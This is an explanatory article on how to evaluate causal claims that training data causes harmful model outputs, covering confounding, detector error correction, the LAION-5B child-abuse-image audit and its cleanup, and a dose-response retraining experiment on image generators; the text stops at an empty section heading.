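# Evidence standards for causal claims linking training data to model harms

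## What a claim about training data and harm asserts

Generative AI models, such as chatbot language models and image generators, learn from very large collections of examples. A causal claim about training data and harm is a claim that a model behaves harmfully because of something in those examples. People make such claims when, for example, a chatbot encourages self-harm or an image generator produces violent or sexual pictures. Others reply that the data hardly matter because safeguards added later deal with the problem, which is also a causal claim. Either claim may be right about a given model. But "the data caused it" can mean at least six different things, and people often treat evidence for one as if it settled another.

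### Where data and safeguards enter

Developers train a language model in stages. Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data, a general corpus from which the model learns to predict the next piece of text. Midtraining continues on a smaller, higher-quality corpus. Post-training then shapes the model's conduct with example conversations or with rewards for preferred answers. For example, in *Alignment Pretraining*, a study of how text about AI affects the models trained on it, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained language models on 500 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) and midtrained them on 50 billion. Their post-training began with 2.15 million conversations, about 4 billion tokens over two passes, and ended with 270,000 pairs of a better and a worse answer.

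Harmful material can enter at any of these stages, and so can material meant to counteract it. About 150,000 of those conversations were safety examples. Image generators are trained in a similar way, but on captioned images instead of text. Many also rely on a text encoder, a separate component that turns the user's prompt into numbers and has its own training data.

A downstream mitigation is a safeguard that a developer applies after pretraining. Teaching a model to refuse certain requests changes the model itself, while a filter that blocks prompts or checks outputs changes only what reaches the user. Anyone who claims that "the model" is harmful or safe therefore has to say whether they mean the pretrained model, the post-trained model, or the service with its filters switched on.

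### Counterfactual, confounder, intervention, estimand

On the most common modern account, a cause is something that makes a difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) traces the idea to David Hume's remark, "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed", which David Lewis developed into a full theory in 1973. For a claim about training data, the counterfactual is how the same model would behave if it had never seen the data at issue. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) expresses this in statistical notation, with a stage of training as the treatment. Y(1) is the outcome if the stage takes place, and Y(0) is the outcome if it does not. The effect is Y(1) − Y(0), but only one of the two outcomes can be measured for any finished model.

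Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, give the comparison a usable form for image generators. Let p be the contamination rate, the share of training items that a stated detector flags as harmful. Let q(p) be the expected share of harmful outputs from a model trained on a corpus with that rate, averaged over the chance involved in training and in generating images. The effect of moving from a rate p0 to a rate p1 is then

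q(p1) − q(p0).

Comparing two off-the-shelf models would not give this difference, because of confounders, which are common causes of both the supposed cause and the outcome. For example, a company in a hurry may collect images carelessly, which raises p, and also skimp on safety work, which raises the share of harmful outputs. Its models would then look worse at high contamination even if the flagged images had no influence. Friedrich and colleagues tested 17 open-weight image generators (models whose parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, are public) and found that the share of unsafe outputs rose by about 6 percentage points per year of release. Training data may have caused the rise, but so may greater realism or differences in what providers choose to block. Because the datasets are secret and the set-ups vary, the trend is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

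More data of the same kind would not correct a biased estimate. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends harder questions to a larger model. As a result, the system's logs make the larger model look worse than it is. The paper also discusses an automated judge biased towards long answers. Collecting more of its verdicts would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

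An intervention avoids the confounder by setting the cause directly. Friedrich and colleagues sorted one corpus into flagged and unflagged images, mixed the two to reach chosen values of p, and trained the same architecture with the same settings on each mixture. The share of unsafe outputs was 16.6% at zero contamination and 20.6% at 1.2%, a 4-point difference that haste or lax policy cannot explain.

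Interpreting the 4 points requires stating the estimand, which is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, including its comparison, outcome and conditions. Nine in ten of the test prompts were adversarial, meaning that they aimed at unsafe images. On ordinary prompts, the same models gave about 1% unsafe outputs at every contamination rate. "Contamination makes the model less safe" is therefore true for adversarial prompts but unsupported for ordinary ones. The measured rate also depends on which classifier judges the outputs, since four automated classifiers put the uncontaminated model's rate anywhere from 9.2% to 19.3%.

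*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the point to single training examples. It defines an example's influence by the behaviour measured, the change made to the example, and the training process that follows. In a clothing-image classifier simple enough for exact calculation, removing examples and giving them extra weight produced different rankings of which examples mattered most, so the difference was not due to approximation. Two competent studies can therefore disagree about which data matter because they measured different kinds of influence.

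### Six claims in one wording

The words "the data caused it" can stand for any of the following.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The harmful material is in the corpus | Inspection of the corpus |
| Effect | The material changes the model's outputs | Models trained with and without it |
| Dependence | Without the material the behaviour would vanish | The rate that remains after removal |
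| Production | Adding the material is enough to produce the behaviour | A model without the behaviour, before and after the addition |
| Share | The material accounts for a stated part of the harmful outputs | A comparison plus a rule for dividing the credit |
| Injury | The changed outputs hurt people | Evidence about users and victims |

Suppose an image generator is trained on a million images, 10,000 of them flagged. The claim that the training data contains flagged images is true, and the contamination rate is 1%. But if the model produces 50 harmful images on 1,000 test prompts, and a twin trained without the flagged images also produces 50, the flagged images have no effect. Investigators auditing LAION-5B, a public index of web images, found suspected child sexual abuse material. This too is evidence of presence, and showing an effect on a model's outputs requires a further comparison.

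Now suppose the counts are 120 with the flagged images and 80 without. The images have an effect, but two thirds of the behaviour remains without them, so the claim that the behaviour depends on them is false. The 16.6% that Friedrich and colleagues measured at zero contamination is also behaviour that remains without the contaminating material.

A behaviour can depend on training data that would not produce it alone. Suppose the generator gives 120 harmful images only if it was trained on the flagged images and also went through a round of post-training that makes it follow unusual requests. Removing the flagged images would then eliminate the behaviour, but adding them to a model without the post-training would not produce it. Epidemiologists would call the images a necessary but not sufficient cause. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* illustrates the distinction with contaminated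 drinking water and cholera, where a person who drinks the water falls ill only if other factors are also in place.

Pearce and Vandenbroucke (2019), in *Educational note*, discuss phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder that impairs intellectual development. It requires both certain genes and a diet high in the amino acid phenylalanine. Almost everybody eats such a diet, so genes alone seem to determine who falls ill, yet changing the diet prevents the disease. The effect of training data could be hidden in the same way. If every developer draws on much the same web, every model will have seen much the same harmful material, and differences in conduct between models will follow differences in post-training. An observer who compared those models would conclude that the data do not matter, and could be quite wrong.

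A claim about a source's share of the harm needs even more care, because the share can depend on whether the source is added to a clean corpus or removed from the full one. Suppose adding the flagged images to a clean corpus raises the number of harmful images the model generates from 0 to 30, so the claim that they produce harm is true. Suppose also that a second source yields 110 harmful images on its own, and the two together yield 120. Dividing 30 by 120 would credit the flagged images with a quarter of the harm, but removing them from the full corpus lowers the count only from 120 to 110, a share of about 8%.

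The shares of a harm attributed to different causes don't have to add up to 100%. If a behaviour needs both images and post-training, removing either one eliminates it, so each accounts for 100%. *The causal pie model* repeats an example from the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman, in which a lamp needs a bulb, a wire, a closed switch, a power grid and a power source. Each is fully responsible for the light, so the shares total 500%. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* notes that the fractions of a disease attributed to separate exposures may also sum to more than the whole. So if a study found that a third of a model's harmful outputs were due to its data, other causes could still account for more than two thirds. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes a similar mistake about breast cancer, where people have taken a figure of about 25% for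 the major risk factors to mean that 75% of the disease has no known cause.

A claim about harm also depends on which cases are counted. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* (Gatto and Campbell, 2010), following earlier work by Greenland and Robins, distinguishes excess cases, which would not have occurred during the study without the exposure, from etiologic cases, which the exposure helped cause, whether or not something else would have caused them later. The generator described earlier produces 120 harmful images, or 80 without the flagged material. That material may have helped to form 70 of the 120, of which 30 would have arisen by another route without it. Removing it therefore lowers the total by only the other 40. The share attributed to the flagged material is a third if excess cases are counted and 58% if etiologic cases are counted. Comparing the totals does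 not identify which 40 images are the excess cases.

The last claim can be false even if the figure for the share is sound. If only the company's own testers ever send adversarial prompts, the 40 extra images injure nobody outside the company. A single image of a real schoolgirl, passed around her class, can seriously injure her while barely changing the rate of harmful outputs. Estimating injury requires counting the people affected and knowing who used the model and what happened to the output. Friedrich and colleagues use "unsafe" to mean unsafe by the rules of their classifiers, and they decline to draw conclusions about illegal content. People who answer that safeguards deal with the problem are usually disputing injury, or the effect on what users finally see. They may be right about that even if the training data does affect the underlying model.

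### When two sources each suffice

In the cases so far, removing the material has been a fair test of whether it matters. The test fails under overdetermination, where two causes are both present and either would have been enough on its own. The standard example, also given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a victim whom several assassins shoot at the same moment. The victim would still have died if any one of them had not fired.

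Suppose a chatbot trained on a forum and a collection of stories gives 120 harmful answers in 1,000. Training on either source alone would also have produced 120, and training on neither would have produced none. Removing only one source therefore changes nothing, and a developer who tested each removal separately might clear both sources, though together they account for all of the behaviour. Philosophers do not agree on whether each source then counts as a cause, and Lewis thought such cases were too unclear to test a theory of causation. For practical purposes, it is enough to report which removals were tested and whether any test removed both sources together.

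In the closely related case of preemption, one assassin fires and the other, seeing this, holds back. The counterpart in data work occurs when a developer deletes a source and refills the corpus to its old size with data that happens to contain the same sort of material.

*When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) analyzes a model of learning in which one example is enough to learn a pattern. It proves that if m examples cover a pattern and m is at least two, removing any one of them has no effect, because the others still cover it. Removing all m loses the full value of the pattern, ρ. The Shapley value instead averages an example's contribution over every order in which the examples might arrive. Only the first to arrive contributes anything, so each example's Shapley value is ρ/m. With five examples and a pattern worth 10 points, each example is worth nothing by removal and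 2 points by the Shapley value. Adding up individual scores can also overstate a group's effect. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) points out that two near-duplicates may each look highly influential, even though adding both has roughly the same effect as adding one.

Real corpora contain many near-copies, so it is hard to remove a text completely. For *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), researchers picked passages that a language model could complete word for word, deleted every stretch of the corpus that shared a run of n tokens with them, and retrained. The new model still completed some of the passages, partly because shorter overlaps had survived the deletion. Other passages were predictable enough that a model could work out the continuation without having seen it. A null result after removal may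 therefore mean that the material had no influence, that equivalent material remained, or that the behaviour never needed a specific source.

Claims about large models also make more sense for groups of data, such as a whole forum or everything a detector flags, than for single examples. *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (2024) observes that removing one example from billions is unlikely to change a model's outputs to a statistically significant degree.

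### Why direct tests are rare

The direct test is to train the model again without the data, or with more of it. Outsiders can seldom do this because most developers keep their corpora secret, which also leaves outsiders guessing whether the data was included at all. The law also prevents some tests. Friedrich and colleagues could not legally train on material such as child sexual abuse images, so their experiment did not measure the effect of the content that worries people most.

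Much of what remains would take too much computing time. Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 processor-hours on Nvidia H100 data-centre processors for each pretraining run of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, equivalent to about 104 days on eight processors. At that rate, comparing four corpora takes 80,000 processor-hours, and training each model three times to measure how much the results vary by chance takes 240,000. Frauen and colleagues call full retraining for every candidate data mixture "often infeasible" and note that developers fall back on rules of thumb or small-scale experiments, which leaves open whether the result holds for a larger model.

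*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports many pretraining experiments carried out within a single training run. This spreads the cost of the run across the experiments, but it works only if they do not interfere with one another. In one experiment, the researchers removed 1,000 memorised sequences from the corpus. They then had to scan the text inserted for all the other experiments in case it reintroduced those sequences.

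## Measuring what the dataset contains

The contamination rate p depends on the detector used to measure it, so a claim about the effect of harmful data can be no more precise than the search that found the data. To audit a corpus, the auditor defines the category of harmful items, chooses detectors, runs them, estimates what they missed, and reports a rate with a range. An audit that stops after running the detectors gives only a count of hits, which may be far above or far below the number of harmful items.

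### Defining the category

The choice of definition can change the count severalfold. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* describes an audit of NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to build nudity detectors. The Centre, a charity that also runs Canada's tipline for online child abuse, counted nearly 680 images that it knew or suspected to be abusive images of minors. Just over 120 of them showed identified or known victims. The audit therefore supports a rate of about 1 in 1,000 if suspected images are included, or about 1 in 6,000 if only images of identified or known victims are counted.

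Age is a particular problem because it is often impossible to tell from a picture. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) quotes Kathryn Seigfried-Spellar, a forensics researcher at Purdue University, who refuses to collect images from adult forums on Reddit because she cannot verify that the people in them are over 18. Countries also have different laws on intimate images published without consent. A usable definition needs a rule for whether auditors should count such cases, exclude them or report them separately.

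### Choosing and running detectors

Much of the search for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) relies on hashes, short strings that a program computes from a file. Global Platform for Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly* distinguishes two kinds. A cryptographic hash, such as MD5 or SHA-1, shows whether two files are identical, and changing a single pixel produces a different hash. Perceptual hashes are similar for images that look alike, so a program can use them to find resized or compressed copies. The most widespread perceptual system is Microsoft's PhotoDNA. *Do You See What I See?* (2022) reports that PhotoDNA first converts the image to greyscale and shrinks it to 400 by 400 pixels.

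Both kinds of hash find only items that are already on a list, so they miss new abuse images. A clean result means only that the corpus contains no recognisable copy of a listed image. Microsoft and the keepers of the main US database withhold details of the matching so that offenders cannot evade the system. *Do You See What I See?* points out that this also prevents independent audits of how well the matching works.

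A classifier is a model that has learned from examples to recognise a category, and it can flag items that nobody has seen before. It also misses some harmful items and flags some harmless ones. The auditor chooses the score above which an item is flagged, and lowering that threshold finds more harmful items but also flags more harmless ones.

Human readers can judge context and spot things that no list or classifier covers. They are too slow to read a web-scale corpus, so they read random samples, and researchers measure the other detectors against their judgments. Most US institutions may not lawfully view abuse images, so researchers there depend on bodies such as the Canadian Centre to review them.

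### Estimating what the detectors miss

Three quantities are needed here. Prevalence, written π, is the true share of harmful items in the corpus. Recall, r, is the share of harmful items that the detector finds. Specificity, s, is the share of harmless items that it correctly leaves alone. If a developer filters a corpus of N items, the number of harmful items left is

N × π × (1 − r).

*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu et al., 2025) tests filters meant to remove every image of a child from a dataset. Suppose a developer applies such a filter to a billion images. If 5% of them show children and the detector has a recall of 94%, the filter removes 47 million and leaves 3 million. Recall has to be measured on images like those in the dataset, because a detector that finds 94% of children in clear portraits may find far fewer in crowd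 scenes or blurred snapshots. At a recall of 80%, 10 million images of children would remain.

An auditor may instead read a random sample and find nothing. The chance of drawing n clean items in a row is (1 − π)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for π gives an upper bound, at 95% confidence, of about

3/n.

If a random sample of n items contains no harmful ones, the 95% upper confidence bound on their prevalence is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 clean samples, the prevalence could still be 0.1%, or a million items in a dataset of a billion. This bound holds only if the people reading the sample recognise every harmful item. If they catch only 80%, it rises to 0.125%, or 1.25 million items.

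When the detector does flag something, the share it flags is a mixture of correct and false hits, π × r + (1 − π) × (1 − s). Solving for the true prevalence gives

π = (observed rate + s − 1) / (r + s − 1).

The Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests, can correct a prevalence estimate for a detector's errors. Suppose a detector with 80% recall and 99.5% specificity flags 1.2% of an image corpus as harmful. The true prevalence is then (0.012 − 0.005)/(0.80 − 0.005), or about 0.9%. In a million images, the detector flags 12,000, of which about 7,000 are harmful and 5,000 are not, and it misses about 1,800 harmful ones.

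The corrected figure depends heavily on specificity. The prevalence would be 1.4% if the true specificity were 99.9%, but only 0.25% if it were 99.0%. At 98.8%, false hits alone would account for every flag. An auditor who has not measured specificity to within a few tenths of a point therefore cannot say much about how common such a rare category is.

In 2025 Amazon scanned billions of publicly available items for known abuse images before training its models. It sent 1,098,047 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such material. When the source of the reports became public in January 2026, a post from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, took all of them to be known images of real victims. Amazon said, in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), that it set an "over-inclusive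 threshold" for matches and expected many false positives. In April, Amazon (2026) told Senator Charles Grassley that human reviewers had confirmed 4,376 of the reports and that the other 99.60% were false.

The scan produced about 250 false matches for each true one. If it covered two billion items, the detector wrongly flagged only about 0.05% of the harmless ones, a specificity above 99.9%, but abuse images were so rare that false matches still outnumbered true ones. The false matches also distorted public statistics. NCMEC counted 1.5 million reports related to generative AI in 2025, and nearly three quarters of these were matches that Amazon later retracted. The 4,376 confirmed images are a minimum, since a scan for known images cannot detect new ones.

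### Reporting a rate with a range

If a category is not too rare, an auditor can avoid assuming values for recall and specificity by checking a sample of flagged items and a sample of unflagged ones. In the earlier example of a million images, the detector flagged 12,000 and left 988,000 unflagged. Reviewers check 500 flagged images and find 295 harmful, which suggests about 7,080 harmful images among all those flagged. They check 3,000 unflagged images and find 5 harmful, which suggests about 1,650 more. The estimated total is 8,730 harmful images, or 0.87% of the dataset.

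Five hits is a small number, however, and is consistent with anything from about 530 to 3,840 missed images. This puts the estimate between roughly 0.8% and 1.1%, before adding the smaller uncertainty about the flagged images. Because most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged images, checking more of them would narrow the range faster than checking more flagged images.

Random sampling fails for the rarest categories. In LAION-5B, the public index of web images mentioned earlier, the matches known by 2024 came to about one entry in 2.6 million. Auditors would need a random sample of nearly 8 million entries for a 95% chance of finding even one. They have to search where they expect to find matches instead, which gives a minimum count rather than an estimated rate.

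### The audit of LAION-5B

LAION, a German non-profit, built LAION-5B from a broad crawl of the web. The dataset lists about 5.85 billion images, each with a link, a caption and a few scores, including the probability that the image is "unsafe". It does not contain the images themselves, so anyone training a model on it has to download them. Several versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion were trained on parts of it.

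Thiel (2023) published the audit in December 2023 as *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. He set out to measure how far abuse images may have played a role in training such models. Thiel worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studies the misuse of technology, and later explained the procedure to Hendrix (2023) in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. The project began in September 2023 with an outside tip about suspicious entries. Those entries produced no matches but led Thiel's team to look for a better method.

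The team submitted links to PhotoDNA, which fetched each image and compared it with known material, so nobody at Stanford had to download or view the images. The service accepted five requests per second by default, so checking the whole index would have taken 37 years. The researchers started with the entries that LAION's classifier had rated most likely to be unsafe. They sent the matches to the Canadian Centre, whose staff could lawfully view the images and reject false matches.

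They then used the confirmed images to find others. LAION-5B came with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what an image shows. Images with similar content have similar embeddings. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that PhotoDNA had matched 27 images in one segment of the index. A search for their nearest neighbours produced 2,773 further candidates, of which about 1,954 were still online, and PhotoDNA matched 88 of these. Only 43 of the 88 were distinct images, and some appeared up to eight times.

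To find material not on any list, the team ran unmatched candidates through a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, and passed the highest-scoring ones to the Canadian Centre. Finally, they compared exact hashes in the index with a database from NCMEC. The search found 3,226 suspected abuse images, and outside bodies validated 1,008 of them, or about 1 in 5.8 million of the images in the index.

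Thiel's report calls the result "a significant undercount" and gives four reasons, which 404 Media quotes. The industry's hash lists are incomplete. Many images had gone offline before the audit. The team had no access to the original set of images that LAION had processed, and the classifier used to decide where to look was inaccurate. Only the loss of offline images is quantified. About 30% of the links that the team checked were dead. If dead links were as likely as live ones to have led to abuse images, the true count would be about 43% higher. Thiel told Hendrix that abuse images probably disappear faster than others, and his "gut feeling" was that the index held two to five times what he had found. That would be 2,000 to 5,000 images based on the validated count of 1,008, which is the firm lower bound, or 6,500 to 16,000 based on the suspected count.

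### What the audit showed about the models

An image's presence in the index does not prove that a particular model learned from it, because developers often use only part of an index and some links may already have been dead when they downloaded the images. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024) nevertheless stated, when the index returned that year, that any model trained on it had been trained on abusive material. Stability AI, the company behind most versions of Stable Diffusion, said it had trained its models on a filtered subset. Exposure is more likely for the earliest versions, since according to Thiel their developers used a broad cross-section of the index, including the entries rated unsafe.

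Thiel's report was more cautious than much of the coverage about how the abuse material influenced models. An image generator trained on adult pornography and ordinary photographs of children may be able to combine the two without training on any abuse images. Thiel wrote that the amount of abuse material did not necessarily show a drastic influence on the outputs beyond this ability, though it "likely" had some. He was also concerned that repeated copies of one image could teach a model to reproduce a specific victim's likeness. He did not compare any models, so the effect remained a reasonable conjecture.

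Some of Thiel's recommendations do not depend on that conjecture. Fortune (2023) reported that he wanted platforms to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion for download, particularly where people often used it to make abusive images and nothing blocked them. This argument is based on what the model can do, regardless of which part of the training data gave it that ability.

### The cleaned re-release

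LAION withdrew the index as soon as it learned of the audit, and in August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. LAION (2024) reports that the Canadian Centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, supplied about 16.2 million hashes of known images and links, and Thiel supplied another 3,114. LAION compared these with exact hashes it had computed for the original images in early 2023. The Canadian list matched 1,129 entries, the British list 18 and Thiel's list 1,714. The lists overlapped, so LAION removed 2,236 entries in total, including the 1,008 from the audit.

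If LAION had deleted only the 2,236 entries, anyone could have compared the two versions of the dataset and obtained a list of links to abuse images. To hide them, LAION also removed about 65 million other entries that scored above 0.95 for being unsafe and had suspicious words in their captions. In a stricter version, it lowered the threshold to 0.45 and removed 176 million. These deletions may well have caught abuse images that were on no list, but nobody knows how many.

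LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound on the links to potential abuse images known to its partners. It did not open any of the links, and it estimates that about 1,228 were dead. That description is fair for someone downloading the images in 2024, but it is less reassuring about a model trained in 2022, because some of the dead links may have worked then.

LAION also concludes from its search that there are at most one to two thousand suspected links, but a search for known items cannot put an upper bound on the number of unknown ones. Exact hashes would also have missed altered copies of known images. About 1,400 of the hashes that Thiel supplied matched nothing in LAION's records, perhaps because websites had re-encoded some of the images in the meantime.

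The 0.95 threshold raises a similar doubt. LAION chose it because nearly all the matches had scored above 0.99, but Thiel's team had begun its search among the high-scoring entries, so high scores were bound to be common among its finds. Even so, Thiel sent LAION the hashes of 92 samples that scored below 0.95, which the threshold alone would have left in the index. LAION could verify that no remaining entry exactly matched the lists it used, but not how many of the removed links led to illegal images or whether the remaining 5.5 billion entries contain any.

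### How detector errors distort an estimate of effect

When an experiment varies the contamination rate, errors in the detector that sorted the data make the actual rates differ from the intended ones. Suppose researchers use the detector from the earlier example, with 80% recall and 99.5% specificity, to sort a million images. They train one model on unflagged images only and another on a mixture with 1.2% flagged images. About 0.18% of the unflagged images are harmful ones that the detector missed, and only 59% of the flagged images are harmful. The corpora labelled 0% and 1.2% therefore contain about 0.18% and 0.88% harmful images.

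In general, if a is the harmful share of the flagged pile and b is the harmful share of the unflagged pile, the true difference between two corpora is

(p1 − p0) × (a − b).

Here a nominal difference of 1.2 points is an actual difference of 0.7 points. If harmful outputs rise in proportion to harmful images, and the falsely flagged images have no effect, the estimated effect per point of contamination will be about 59% of the true effect. A weak effect could then be too small to distinguish from noise.

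The missed images also affect how to interpret the harmful outputs of the model at zero contamination. The 0.18% may have caused some of these outputs, which would otherwise seem independent of harmful data. The error would be largest if the first few harmful images in a corpus cause most of the harm. One precaution is to filter the unflagged images again with other detectors, as Friedrich and colleagues did with four.

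Other errors make an effect look larger than it is. Suppose researchers use the same detector to sort the training data and to judge the outputs, and it mistakes beach photographs for pornography. A model trained on the flagged images will produce more beach scenes, the detector will flag those too, and the researchers will find an effect even if no harmful image was involved. Using a different detector or human reviewers to judge the outputs reduces this risk. Detector errors can also distort comparisons between corpora. If the detector wrongly flags 0.5% of photographs and 1.5% of paintings, a corpus of paintings will look one percentage point more contaminated than an equally harmless corpus of photographs.

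Errors also tend to cluster in certain kinds of material. A text detector trained mostly on English may miss harmful passages in other languages, and a hash list will contain more images that have circulated for years than recent ones. If removing the flagged items does not change the model's behaviour, that result applies only to the kind of material the detector can find. To extend it to the whole category, researchers would need people to label samples of both flagged and unflagged items, separately for each language or type of image, and would have to report each corpus's corrected contamination rate alongside the nominal one.

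## Changing the data and retraining the model

A retraining experiment compares models trained with and without the flagged items. This removes most of the confounders that affect comparisons between released models. The result still depends on what replaces the removed data, how long training lasts, how many models the researchers train, which prompts they use, and who judges the outputs.

### Remove, add or replace

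Removing the suspect material comes closest to what a developer does when filtering a corpus. But a filter also removes text it was not meant to catch. Frauen and colleagues note that toxicity filters, for example, may remove a disproportionate amount of text in dialect. A simple comparison of models trained with and without the filtered text could not separate the effect of removing toxic text from any effect of removing dialect.

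Adding material to the training data tests whether that material is enough to produce a behaviour. This works even for material so rare that removing it would change little. Replacing material keeps the size of the corpus constant, but the result then depends on what replaces it. Suppose a developer replaces 10,000 violent photographs in a set of a million with landscapes. The new training data contains less violence, but also fewer people, streets and crowds. If the new model draws fewer violent scenes, any of these differences could be responsible. Peaceful pictures of people, streets and crowds would be a better replacement.

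Even plain removal involves some replacement if the amount of training stays fixed, because the model trains more on the remaining examples. Friedrich and colleagues trained every model for 100,000 steps. At each step, the model processed 256 images and adjusted its parameters, so it processed 25.6 million images in total, counting repeats. Each image was used about three times in a dataset of eight million and 256 times in a dataset of 100,000. When the researchers removed the flagged 1.2% of the largest dataset, the remaining images took up the roughly 310,000 uses this freed. The researchers could have fixed the number of passes through the data instead, but models trained on the smaller datasets would then have received far less training.

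Whether an effect appears can depend on how long the model is trained. After 25,000 steps, the models trained at 0% and 1.2% contamination produced nearly the same rates of unsafe outputs, 33.5% and 33.7%. After 50,000 steps, the rates were 18.4% and 23.5%. A second pair of training runs followed the same pattern. Researchers who had stopped at a quarter of the planned training would have concluded that the flagged images had no effect.

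### Seven datasets, seven models

The experiment began with 7.94 million captioned images, most made with the FLUX family of image generators and the rest with Midjourney. LlavaGuard, an automated safety classifier, flagged 96,000 of them, or 1.2%. Friedrich and colleagues built seven datasets from this corpus and trained a separate 1.2-billion-parameter image generator on each.

| Images in dataset | Flagged share | Flagged images | Viewings of flagged images | Unsafe outputs |
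|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0% | 0 | 0 | 16.6% |
| 7.94 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 0.31 million | 20.6% |
| 8.24 million | 5.0% | 412,000 | 1.28 million | 25.5% |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 2.46 million | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 0.31 million | 21.5% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 0.31 million | 23.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 2.46 million | 26.2% |

The first four rows show a dose–response relationship, meaning how the outcome changes as the amount of the suspected cause increases. The share of unsafe outputs rises steeply at first and then levels off. Between 0% and 1.2% contamination, it rises by about 3.3 percentage points for each additional point of flagged images. That rate falls to 1.3 points between 1.2% and 5%, and to only 0.2 between 5% and 9.6%. A model three times as large gave similar results, with 16.3% unsafe outputs at zero contamination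 and 19.7% at 1.2%.

The researchers summarised the relationship with a Hill curve, which pharmacologists use for drugs whose effect levels off:

q(p) = q₀ + E × pⁿ / (Kⁿ + pⁿ).

Here q₀ is the rate without flagged images (16.6%), E is the largest possible addition (10.6 points), K is the contamination rate that yields half of that addition (1.2%), and n sets the steepness (1.16). The curve fits the data closely, but this is expected because it has four adjustable parameters and the seven datasets cover only four contamination rates. The predicted ceiling of about 27% needs tests at higher contamination rates.

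The two most contaminated of the large datasets, at 5% and 9.6%, also differ from the others in composition. To reach those levels, the researchers added copies of flagged images, drawn in equal numbers from nine categories such as nudity, violence and weapons. As a result, individual images were repeated more often and rare categories made up a larger share. The curve may flatten partly because the later doses contained no new images.

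The categories also had unequal effects, which a single contamination rate does not show. Weapons made up 37.5% of the flagged images in the original corpus but accounted for only 0.8 points of the 4-point increase at 1.2% contamination, while nudity made up 27.9% and accounted for 1.8 points. Hate and self-harm showed no consistent trend across the seven datasets.

### How many models are enough

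A model trained twice on the same data will usually behave a little differently each time, because training is partly random. Since the unit of replication is the training run, ten thousand images from one model show precisely how that model behaves but count as only one observation of its dataset's effect.

Friedrich and colleagues trained five models at 0% contamination and five at 1.2%. They tested each model five times, generating 10,000 images per test with a different random seed each time. At 1.2%, the five models averaged between 21.6% and 22.0% unsafe outputs. At 0%, they ranged from 14.5% to 19.3%, with a standard deviation of about 2 points. The sampling error of one 10,000-image test is about 0.4 points. Comparing one model from each group could therefore have produced a difference anywhere from 2.3 to 7.5 points, and the usual error bar would have made any of these results look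 precise.

The supplement to the study treats all 25 tests as independent and gives a 95% confidence interval of 16.7% to 18.8% for the uncontaminated models. Using the five model averages instead widens the interval to about 15.3% to 20.1%. The evidence for a contamination effect still holds after this correction, since all five uncontaminated models scored below all five contaminated ones. If the flagged images had no effect, the chance of that order would be 1 in 252.

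The published table of these tests has a flaw. In both groups, the first row and the first column contain identical numbers, so some entries are probably copies of others. Without that row and column, the comparison has four models per group. The groups still do not overlap, and the average difference is 3.8 points, with an interval of roughly 1 to 7.

The researchers replicated the other conditions much less. They trained a second model at 9.6% and found a rate within 0.4 points of the first. They trained only one model at 5%. The evidence for an effect between 0% and 1.2% is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact shape of the curve above 1.2%.

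### Proportion, count and exposure

In a corpus of fixed size, raising the proportion of flagged images also raises their number, so their effects are hard to separate. The last three datasets in the table keep the proportion at 1.2% while the corpus shrinks from eight million images to one million and then to 100,000. The rate of unsafe outputs rose from 20.6% to 21.5% and then to 23.5%, though it should have fallen if the number of flagged images determined the outcome. The researchers attribute the increase in the smallest dataset to a loss of variety.

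The matched-count comparison supports the same conclusion. With the same 96,000 flagged images in the training data, the model trained on a corpus of eight million images produced 20.6% unsafe outputs, and the model trained on one million produced 26.2%. But because the training budget was fixed, the second model processed flagged images eight times as often (2.46 million viewings against 0.31 million). Either the higher proportion of flagged images or the greater exposure to them could therefore explain the difference.

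To separate these explanations, Friedrich and colleagues trained another model at 0.6% contamination for 200,000 steps, twice the usual length. In the second half of training, its total exposure to flagged images doubled, but its rate of unsafe outputs rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%. By the end, it had seen flagged images about as often as the 1.2% model had after 100,000 steps. The 1.2% model's rate on the same 4,000 prompts was 20.0%.

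This supports proportion over exposure, but not decisively, because the final gap is 1.2 points, each rate has a sampling error of about 0.6 points, and the researchers trained only one model at 0.6%. They limit their conclusion to a fixed training budget. They write that filtering a fixed fraction is equally effective at one million and eight million images. The main design could not test this directly because it had no uncontaminated model at one million. A later model trained on 769,000 unflagged images gave 15.3%, close to the large model's 16.6%, which makes the claim plausible.

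### Prompts and judges

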